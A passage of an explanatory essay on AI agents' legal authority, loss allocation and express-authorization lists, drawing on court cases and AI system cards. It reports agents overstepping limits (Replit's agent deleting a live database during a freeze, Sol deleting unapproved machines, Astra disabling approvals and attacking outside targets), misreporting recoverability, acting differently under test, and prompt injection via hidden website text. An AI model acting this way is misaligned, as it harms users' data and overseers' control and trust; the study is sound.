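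The group that set rules did worst, with an average of 4.2 of the seven unrequested actions going ahead, compared with 2.8 for people who reviewed every action and 3.2 for those with the automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" 81 percent of the time, so their rules settled little in advance. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, while people who reviewed every action without setting rules approved only 40 percent. Perhaps setting rules made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger, although the study doesn't establish this.

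The comparison wasn't fully random, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group that set rules, and the difference from the automated reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Approving an unrequested action also isn't always a mistake. Every participant in the rules group who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and many travelers would welcome the call. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that people make firm decisions just because a form lists the right categories.

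It also suggests that a prompt's wording matters. People who saw all 18 requests refused about 60 percent of the unrequested actions, far more than the share of dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ in many ways, but "post publicly that the user is traveling" is much easier to understand than a line of code.

Money limits work even if the principal never reads them. A woman who initials the gift line on the uniform act's form without thinking still has the annual cap. An AI agent with a $20 limit on each purchase couldn't have bought the lounge pass, but it could have bought the $12 travel insurance, another of Yan's unrequested actions. Without a daily limit, it could also make fifty $20 purchases. Money limits don't cover deleted photographs or private messages, which need another kind of limit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a system called ConLeash, which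 reuses an earlier approval only within set boundaries. With a limit like this, permission to delete files in one folder needn't cover the rest of the computer.

Expiry dates suit some principals better than others. Under the uniform act, an agent's authority doesn't lapse with time unless the document says so, so an agent can still change a woman's life insurance when she is 85 under a power she initialed at 60. The absent owner could sensibly let her friend's powers expire when she comes home. But if a woman worried about dementia sets a five-year limit and loses capacity in the fourth year, the power of attorney will expire when she needs it and can no longer renew it. An AI agent's user can renew a permission easily, but has to answer another prompt each time.

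An agent can tell the principal the most by asking for approval just before the act. When the friend finds a buyer for the owner's house, he can tell her the price and the closing date, which neither of them knew when she signed the form. An AI agent can likewise show its user the final price of a flight before it pays. But the description has to match what the agent will do. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action, but the agent did something other than what they expected.

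*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. A better design might ask the user about a purchase or a deletion in plain words and let routine steps go ahead within fixed limits.

A principal with advanced dementia can't answer even a well-worded prompt. She depends on what she decided when she signed, limits that apply even if she didn't read them, and someone else who can ask what her agent is doing.

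## Who bears the loss when an AI agent exceeds its authority

If an AI agent spends ten times what its user intended, someone else has to bear the loss, because the agent has no money, owes no duties and can't be sued. By contrast, when Arthur King gave away Howard Bankerd's house, Bankerd could sue him. A human agent who signs a contract without authority may also owe the counterparty damages, because the law usually treats him as having promised that he had authority.

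The loss falls on the user, the business that deployed the AI agent, the developer that built it or the counterparty. It may be small. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and also mentions the fear that an agent could order a thousand pizzas.

### Rules that attribute the order to a person

The comments to the American Law Institute's *Restatement* treat a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the main American statute on electronic contracts, takes much the same approach. NCCUSL wrote it in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms.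 If a shop's stock program orders 200 chairs from a supplier's website while nobody is watching, the shop has bought them.

Under Section 10, a woman who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. But the section covers only errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's program. If her own AI agent orders 100, she has typed nothing wrong, so she probably has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The site may also have asked the buyer to confirm the order. That would normally defeat her claim, but in this case only the AI agent saw the request.

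The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, is a more recent set of rules that has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is the act of the person who uses the system "for that purpose." That person can't disown an action solely because its outcome was unexpected, so a user whose AI agent spent $5,000 would find it difficult to argue that she used it only for the purpose of spending $500.

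Under Article 8, the counterparty can't rely on an AI agent's action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A pizzeria that receives an order for a thousand pizzas from a one-bedroom apartment should probably call to confirm, but a furniture shop that receives an order for one expensive sofa has no similar sign that the buyer didn't expect the order.

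These rules can leave a user worse off than if the law treated her software as a real agent. Suppose she tells a friend to buy a sofa for no more than $500, and he orders one for $5,000 in her name. The seller can hold her to the order only if it shows apparent authority, which must rest on something she said or did. If her software places the same order and the law treats it as merely her tool, the seller can argue that she placed the order herself.

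### A chatbot's promise and a trading program's price

Two well-known decisions concern businesses whose own software made a costly mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay him.

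Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

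The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. But the result is easy to defend, because the airline chose the chatbot, could test it and was the only party able to correct it. Some businesses accept responsibility for such errors without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl describe a chief executive whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honored the prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

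The sums were much larger in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where software acted on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 a fault cut its system off from outside prices, and the exchange began automatically closing the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether, another cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each if it couldn't find enough orders to set a normal price. The software sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12.

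Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract, whose terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. The majority reasoned that the programs could only do what people had programmed them to do, so it looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the price of 10 to protect B2C2 in an abnormal market, and hadn't known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake.

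Justice Mance dissented. He would have allowed the reversal because any honest trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it works poorly for an AI agent built on a language model, because the developer usually can't say in advance what the agent will offer for a sofa. Mance's approach adapts more easily, since the court asks what a reasonable person would have thought of the order and doesn't need to examine the software. His approach also resembles the test in article 8. If a shop's AI agent sells a $5,000 sofa for $5, the buyer should realize the price is a mistake. If the agent sells it for half price, the buyer may reasonably think there is a sale on, and the shop would probably have to deliver the sofa.

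### A $500 limit and a $5,000 sofa

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a sofa for up to $500, and it orders a made-to-measure one for $5,000. The seller doesn't know about the limit and spends $3,500 making the sofa. The user doesn't want it, and whoever ends up with it can resell it for only $2,000. The mistake therefore wastes $1,500 under any legal rule, but the rule determines who bears that loss.

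| Rule | User | Seller | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is bound | Loses $3,000 | Gains $1,500 | Loses nothing |
| The seller must check, but doesn't | Loses nothing | Loses $1,500 | Loses nothing |
| The user is bound, but the developer reimburses her | Loses nothing | Gains $1,500 | Loses $3,000 |

There is a decent case for binding the user. She chose the AI agent, she benefits when it works, and she could have limited it to a $500 prepaid card. The seller did nothing wrong. But she can't inspect the software or predict when it will ignore her, and binding her lets the seller profit from the mistake, which gives it little reason to watch for orders like hers.

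If the seller has to check and does, it never makes the sofa, and the only loss is the cost of checking. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often AI agents go wrong. If one order in a thousand ends like this one, checking saves the seller an average of $1.50 per order. That easily justifies an automatic check that costs ten cents, but not a $5 phone call to every customer. For a $30 lamp, even the automatic check might cost more than it saves.

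If the developer pays, the same error rate costs it an average of $3 per order, which it would probably pass on to its users. The developer can also do the most to reduce mistakes, and at a lower cost than any individual user, because it sees errors across all its users and can put the $500 limit in ordinary software that blocks a larger payment whatever the language model outputs.

But the developer shouldn't have to pay for every disappointing purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. She set no price limit, so it's hard to say the agent exceeded its authority. Other users might change their minds about a purchase and blame the software. The developer also can't reimburse anyone if it has gone bankrupt.

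It would therefore make sense to hold the developer responsible when its product breaks a clear limit that the developer could have enforced, to have the user bear losses caused by vague instructions, and to deny the seller a profit on an order that any reasonable person would have questioned. The main drawback is that someone has to prove what the user asked for.

Paying by credit card may not protect a user whose AI agent exceeds its authority. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but it defines unauthorized use as use by another "person" without actual, implied or apparent authority. An AI agent isn't a person, and the user gave it her card, so the cap may not apply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the existing payment rules offer only partial analogies for such cases.

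### When the platform objects

A seller can check an AI agent's authority only if it knows it is dealing with one. Amazon sued Perplexity partly because it couldn't easily tell when the assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, was shopping through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

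Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence in March 2026 that Perplexity's assistant entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon." She ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued.

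The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted her order on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the hacking law applies to people who gain access to a computer. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person," and held that the customers had gained access, through their own computers. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an AI agent.

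The ruling helps developers, but its reasoning could hurt the user who got the $5,000 sofa. If she counts as the one entering the store when the assistant does, she may also count as the sofa's buyer. But the court ruled only on access under these laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm).

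The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked what that means for customers. A customer may give Perplexity valid permission to use her account through its software and still break her contract with Amazon by doing so. Goldman worries about people who break such terms unknowingly, but he also sees why the law might respect a website's clear objection.

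Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case and lost on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that unauthorized AI agents violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed." Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already announced that Muse couldn't see people's passwords or payment methods.

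The Perplexity case is still undecided. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, the judge narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on customers reaching Amazon through their own computers, so it may not protect every version of the product.

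### Making authority checkable

Several proposals would let a seller see what an AI agent may do before accepting an order from it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, builds on the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The AI agent would carry three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies and describes the AI agent, and the third, which the user signs, links the two and records what the AI agent may do. The seller's computer can check the signatures in a fraction of a second. If the third credential allows purchases of up to $500, the seller learns this before starting work on the order.

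Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to payments. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and price and signs a "cart mandate" for that purchase. If she wants the AI agent to buy something later without her, she signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price. Either mandate gives the seller and the payment company evidence of what she approved.

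These signatures would prevent the sofa order if someone refused payments above the limit. They would also make the loss easier to assign. A seller that ignored a signed $500 limit has a poor claim to $5,000. A seller that relied on a signed $5,000 limit resembles a bank that accepted a notarized power of attorney in good faith.

But a signature proves only what the user signed. If the AI agent misunderstands her and drafts a mandate for $5,000, she may approve it out of habit, as many of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A website can also contain hidden instructions that trick the AI agent into buying a worthless $499 sofa. The limit she signed would then strengthen the seller's case, even though she never wanted the sofa. Small shops may also not install the software to read mandates unless the law or their payment company requires it.

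The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would let users appoint AI agents to act for them on large platforms on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its AI agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep records that others can check. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) summarized an earlier draft as giving AI agents "a duty of loyalty to their user." Users couldn't waive these duties.

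If the bill passed and Amazon were a covered platform, it couldn't simply shut out a registered assistant. The assistant would have to use a separate, identifiable access channel instead of posing as the customer in her browser, and platforms could still revoke the access of AI agents that behaved badly. The bill would also require a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to prove what a user has authorized.

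The bill doesn't settle the sofa dispute because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it doesn't address when an AI agent can bind its user or how the user, seller, platform and provider should share the loss from an unauthorized act. The FTC could seek penalties from a provider whose AI agent ignored a $500 limit, but that wouldn't necessarily get the user her money back. The firm reported that the bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

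According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), a narrower House bill would give the same standards agency a year to write standards that help companies identify AI agents on their networks and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations. They could help a seller find out whom to ask about an order, but the seller would still have to find out how much the agent is authorized to spend.

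### Whether the word "agent" helps

Lawyers and judges also disagree about whether the comparison with human agents is useful. Stockopedia reported that when the Ninth Circuit heard Amazon's case in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He thought much of the case depended on "the proper analogy." Another judge wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

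Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, take a middle position. They think agency law is a good guide to what can go wrong, because people have long worried about agents who exceed their authority, serve their own interests or confuse outsiders about how much authority they have. But they oppose applying agency law directly to software, because a human agent may behave out of fear of a lawsuit or a wish to keep his job, and software needs different controls.

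Their first control is the application programming interface (API), through which one program makes requests of another. A hotel's API can be set to accept only certain kinds of booking, whatever an AI agent tries to do. They also want developers to train AI agents to be loyal. They find that computer scientists have worked on making AI systems follow human values but have neglected conflicts of interest, such as when an AI agent recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the agent's developer. Finally, they want AI agents to explain their actions, so that a user can stop or reverse a bad purchase.

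This is sensible engineering, and a spending limit that software can't exceed is better than a right to sue over money already lost. But an API helps only if the AI agent uses one. Comet's assistant shopped through the customer's own browser, which is partly why Amazon found it hard to block. Courts would also still have to decide who should pay for the mistakes that better engineering doesn't prevent.

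Critics of the analogy can argue that the word "agent" gives users a false sense of security. A person who hires a real estate agent can expect loyalty and can sue if the agent sells her house to his brother at half price. A user who hears that software is her "agent" may assume that she has similar protection, but the law imposes no duties on the software, and its developer's contract may promise very little. Desai and Riedl add that treating software as a human representative helps people who want to argue that it is conscious.

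Calling the software a tool is more accurate, but courts should be careful about what they infer from that. A seller who accepts a $5,000 order is relying on what the user seemed to want, whereas nobody relies on a hammer's owner in that way when the hammer slips. Agency law has a well-developed test for whether the seller's belief that she wanted the order was reasonable, and a court could apply it to an AI agent without pretending that the software owes anyone loyalty. The user might still lose, since giving software her card and delivery address could reasonably suggest that she had approved the order. But she could at least argue that she had given the seller no reason to believe she would spend $5,000 on a sofa.

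## Whether AI agents need a fixed list of acts requiring express authorization

A user who connects an AI agent to her email, bank account and files has given it something close to a power to "manage my affairs." The developer can require the agent to get her express permission for certain listed acts, much as the Uniform Power of Attorney Act does, or train it to judge what she would want. A developer who prefers a list can't copy one from the law, because for nearly every act, some legal systems require express authorization and others don't.

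| Act | General words are not enough for | General words can be enough for | What mostly explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | An agent under the uniform act, or under a Louisiana or Swiss mandate | An agent under the rule in *King v. Bankerd*, if the circumstances clearly show that the principal intended it | How far the law trusts evidence from outside the document |
| Sale of land | An agent under an ordinary French, Louisiana or Swiss mandate, or the holder of a German Prokura | An agent under the uniform act, or under a French future protection mandate made before a notary | Whether the owner can still give instructions |
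| Borrowing | An agent under a Louisiana mandate, or the manager of a Victorian mine | An agent under the uniform act, or the holder of a Prokura | Whether the job normally involves credit |
| Settling a lawsuit | A lawyer in most American states, or an agent under a Louisiana or Swiss mandate | An agent under the uniform act, or the holder of a Prokura | Whether the agent replaces the principal or can ask her |
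| Sub-delegation | An agent under the uniform act | A common-law agent in a trade that customarily uses helpers | Whether the principal wanted this agent in particular |
| Self-dealing | A trustee, or an agent under a Louisiana mandate | A relative under the uniform act who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest | Whether the agent could easily avoid the conflict |

Each of these lists makes sense for the relationship it governs. The user of an AI agent is usually absent but reachable, so the civil codes' requirement that the agent go back and ask suits her fairly well. But a friend acting for an absent owner might need to ask three questions in a year, and an AI agent could easily have that many in a morning.

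### From hot powers to an AI agent's acts

Desai and Riedl argue that agency law is a guide to what can go wrong with software. If so, the uniform act's hot powers are a natural place to start. Several closely match acts an AI agent might perform.

- Making a gift resembles sending money for nothing in return, or publishing a private file.
- Changing a beneficiary resembles changing who can get into an account, for example by replacing its recovery email address. The user may not notice until she is locked out.
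- Amending a trust resembles rewriting a standing rule that controls later acts, such as a spending limit or a backup schedule.
- Exercising the principal's fiduciary powers resembles using her access to other people's information, such as a doctor's access to patient records.
- Delegating authority resembles starting another AI agent.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its new flagship model, describes a simulation in which a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them, and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra turned on every action available through the helper's connections to chat, source code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. This gave the helper far more power than the job needed. A rule that only required permission to start a helper would not have prevented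 this, because the user had expressly asked for one.

The comparison with human agents is also weaker for delegation. A human agent who delegates may bring in a stranger, but an AI agent that starts five copies of itself to read five documents is using software the user has already chosen. Asking the user to approve every copy would add many prompts but little protection. A better list entry would cover giving another AI agent more power than the task needs, or removing a check on that agent's actions.

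The uniform act's list also leaves out destruction. The absent owner's friend is unlikely to burn her papers by accident, but an AI agent can delete ten years of photographs with one mistaken command. Nobody reads a document first, as an insurer's employee might, because a computer usually carries out any deletion command from an authorized account. So deletion belongs on a list for AI agents, even though there was no reason to include it in the uniform act.

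A fixed list is also harder to apply to computer commands than to legal acts, because a command's name often doesn't show what it does. A person who signs a deed of gift knows she is making a gift, but a routine-looking program like "setup.py" could do almost anything. Whoever enforces the list must first work out which listed acts a command will perform.

### What a list adds

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, compared rules and standards in economic terms in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). On his account, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterward. A rule usually takes more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the problem and decide in advance. A standard usually takes more work to use, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. Rules therefore tend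 to be better when the same situation comes up often, and standards when situations are rare or vary widely.

This argument favors rules for AI agents' common acts because agents act so often. Suppose it costs $10,000 to decide whether purchases need permission and write the rule, and almost nothing to apply it. Under a standard, somebody has to consider each purchase, which costs 50 cents of their time. The rule pays for itself after 20,000 purchases. One AI agent making ten purchases a day would take more than five years to make that many, but 10,000 such agents would take less than five hours.

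An automated reviewer might apply the standard for a tenth of a cent instead, and then the rule wouldn't pay for itself until ten million purchases. That weakens Kaplow's argument for rare acts. But the reviewer decides only when the AI agent tries to act, whereas a user who wants to know tonight whether her agent may sell her shares tomorrow can check a list.

Developers can also test a list more easily. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an AI agent that should ask before "actions that affect the state of the world," such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked in 91.0 percent of the relevant test cases. OpenAI measured three kinds of critical act separately. The agent asked 100 percent of the time before editing permissions, 99.9 percent before sending high-stakes messages and 100 percent before completing financial transactions.

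OpenAI says the 91 percent figure is too low because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. But the gap appeared again a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The general score was between 0.91 and 0.94 for all seven models compared.

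These figures don't prove that naming an act makes a model more careful about it, because payments are easy to recognize and OpenAI probably put more effort into training models to ask about them. Both are still decent reasons to put payments on a list.

A list also limits which acts an AI agent can decide for itself are permitted. OpenAI found that misbehavior in coding work generally came from eagerness to finish combined with overly generous readings of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited." An express-grant rule reverses that assumption for the acts it covers. If purchases are on the list, an agent must get permission before buying something, however good its reason.

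A list of acts requiring express authorization works reliably only if separate software holds each listed act, such as a purchase, until the user answers. If the list is only in the model's instructions, the model can treat a deposit as something other than a purchase and pay it without approval.

### Incomplete instructions

A fixed list of acts requiring express authorization can't tell an AI agent everything it needs to know to carry out an instruction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell, whom to sell it to or how to advertise. A list could require the agent to get permission before borrowing money or signing a lease, but it wouldn't settle whether the user would accept making the money by selling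 miracle diet pills.

Kolt, citing DeMott, points out that principals sometimes give human agents vague instructions on purpose, because they trust the agent's training or can't foresee what will come up. He thinks AI agents can benefit from simple rules, such as a ban on illegal conduct, but will probably need subtler ones too. He also considers training them to be uncertain about what their principals want, which should make them ask more often.

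He also recognizes that asking reduces the value of delegating. OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault, and one of its tests checks whether AI agents avoid clearly requested tasks by asking for permission.

A fixed list also handles context poorly, because the same kind of act can be trivial or serious. Deleting a file might remove a temporary copy or the only copy of a dissertation, and an email might arrange lunch or submit a resignation. Adding conditions, such as requiring authorization to delete only files that have no backup, solves part of the problem, but each condition makes the list harder to apply. The French decree on protected adults raised the same difficulty because it had to distinguish routine sales of shares from dangerous ones.

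Lists also go out of date, as the partnership drafters found with arbitration, but this is a smaller problem for software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company supplies its confirmation policy as written instructions, partly so that it can change the policy quickly. A legislature may take eighty years to revise a list that a developer could revise in an afternoon. But new tools also arrive quickly, and an AI agent may get one before anyone has considered what harm it could do.

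### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI uses both approaches. Operator, the web-browsing AI agent it released in January 2025, refused some high-risk tasks and asked the user before taking critical actions, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had both OpenAI's own policy for high-risk acts and a confirmation policy that businesses building on the model could adjust.

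OpenAI's broader principles read more like agency law. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, recommends limiting the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an AI agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling what it does in the real world. Neither principle names a specific act, and both leave the model to decide which side effects matter.

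Two of OpenAI's safeguards don't fit neatly into either category. ChatGPT agent was supposed to refuse all transfers between financial accounts, so a user couldn't authorize one even by writing "transfer $500 to my sister." In testing, it refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial requests, so some would have gone through anyway. It also had a "watch mode" that applied in sensitive places such as email and bank accounts, whatever the agent was doing there, and paused the work if the user became inactive or looked at something else.

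Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. The company accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but worries that they fail in situations nobody anticipated. For ordinary work, it gives Claude a fairly specific standard, which is to be especially careful about destructive actions and to treat the moment just before one as the best time to pause for a person's confirmation.

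The constitution also contains a short list of absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should hold to these limits even when it can't immediately answer an argument against them. Unlike hot powers, the acts they forbid are ones no user can authorize. But Anthropic wrote the limits down because, for a few acts, it would rather not depend on the model's reasoning in the moment, which is close to the reason for an express-grant rule.

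Singapore's government combined the two in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also from January 2026. The framework advises organizations to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. It suggests categories such as high-stakes and irreversible actions, with examples that include permanently deleting data and making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behavior, which is an open standard. The framework is voluntary, and each organization has to turn the categories into a working list for its own AI agents.

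### How reliably models stay within scope

The Astra report compares models working with and without a written confirmation policy. The policy specified when the model had to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain communications. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, and counted how often something went wrong.

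| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For Sol, the policy cut unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. It helped much less with communications, perhaps because deciding whether a message needs approval takes more judgment than recognizing a purchase.

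Astra without the policy did slightly better on transactions than Sol with it. Supporters of standards can fairly say that better judgment was as effective as a written policy here. But adding the policy still reduced Astra's unauthorized transactions by more than a third, with very little downside. OpenAI designed these tests to cause mistakes, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

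A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI also reports, comes closer to isolating the effect of express words. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

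The second version's instructions contained a prohibition, whereas an express-grant rule would treat silence as a "no." But the result suggests that silence in the instructions is dangerous and that a few clear words can remove most of the danger. It also counts against relying on the model's own reasoning. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and often exceeded them anyway. It tried to ask permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

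Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the report.

Serious overreach was much rarer when OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. In 34 of them, about one in 1,600, an automated monitor flagged Astra for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged Sol in 73. Astra's rate would be excellent for a human assistant who does three tasks a day, but a company whose AI agents do 100,000 tasks a day could expect about 63 such incidents daily if the rate held outside OpenAI.

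### Three failures

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

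Any sensible list would include deleting a live database, and any sensible standard would forbid it during a freeze. Lemkin had already given the AI agent an instruction stricter than either, and the agent ignored it. A written list might have done no better if it relied on the same agent to obey it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the first can't reach the second. This restricts what the agent is able to do, rather than what it is authorized to do.

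The second failure, from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to prevent with a list. A user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might have been lost.

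If the list had said "delete virtual machines only with permission," the user's instruction would have satisfied it in general terms. The protection depended on limiting the permission to the three machines she named. A French owner who authorizes a sale of land can trust her agent to know which land she means, but when an AI agent deletes something, software should check that the target is the one the user approved.

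The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The right remedy depends on how the model exceeded that scope. If it treated acts its instructions didn't mention as permitted, as the earlier Astra did in AISI's simulation, naming more acts could help a great deal. If it ignored express limits, as Replit's AI agent did, longer instructions would be nearly useless, and OpenAI would have to block the acts some other way or train a better model.

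### Two hundred actions a day

A simple calculation shows how a list and a standard might work together. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 actions a day for 500 days, which makes 100,000 actions, and that 100 of them would be harmful. The other assumptions are these:

- A short list covers 5 percent of all actions, or ten a day, but 60 of the 100 harmful ones.
- A reviewing model that applies a standard flags half of the harmful actions it sees and 2 percent of the harmless ones.
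- A user who gets fewer than 20 prompts a day refuses 60 percent of the harmful requests. One who gets 200 a day refuses only 15 percent, which is roughly how often Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

| Design | Prompts a day | Harmful acts stopped | Harmful acts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 200 | 15 | 85 |
| Standard only | 4 | 30 | 70 |
| List only | 10 | 36 | 64 |
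| List, with the standard for everything else | 14 | 48 | 52 |

Under the combined design, the user sees all 60 listed harmful acts and 20 of the 40 unlisted ones. She refuses 60 percent of those 80. Asking her about every act does worst, although it is the only design in which she sees every harmful act.

A longer list can also let more harmful acts through. Suppose a list twice as long covers 70 of the harmful acts. With the list and the standard together, the user sees 85 harmful requests instead of 80, but she gets about 24 prompts a day. If that many prompts make her careless and she refuses only 45 percent of the harmful requests, she stops 38 harmful acts instead of 48. The longer list helps only if she still refuses at least 57 percent.

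Fixed limits stop more harmful acts without taking up her attention. If software blocks 20 of the 60 listed harmful acts, such as deletions in a live database, the combined design stops 56 instead of 48. But the software will also block some deletions the user wants, and she will have to do those herself.

The numbers are invented, and different ones could make the standard perform better than the list. If the reviewer caught 80 percent of harmful acts, the standard alone would stop 48, as many as the combined design in the table, with less than a third of the prompts. A developer with a very good reviewer therefore has less need for a list. But the developer would have to know that the reviewer was that good, which is difficult because models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

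### A short list backed by a standard

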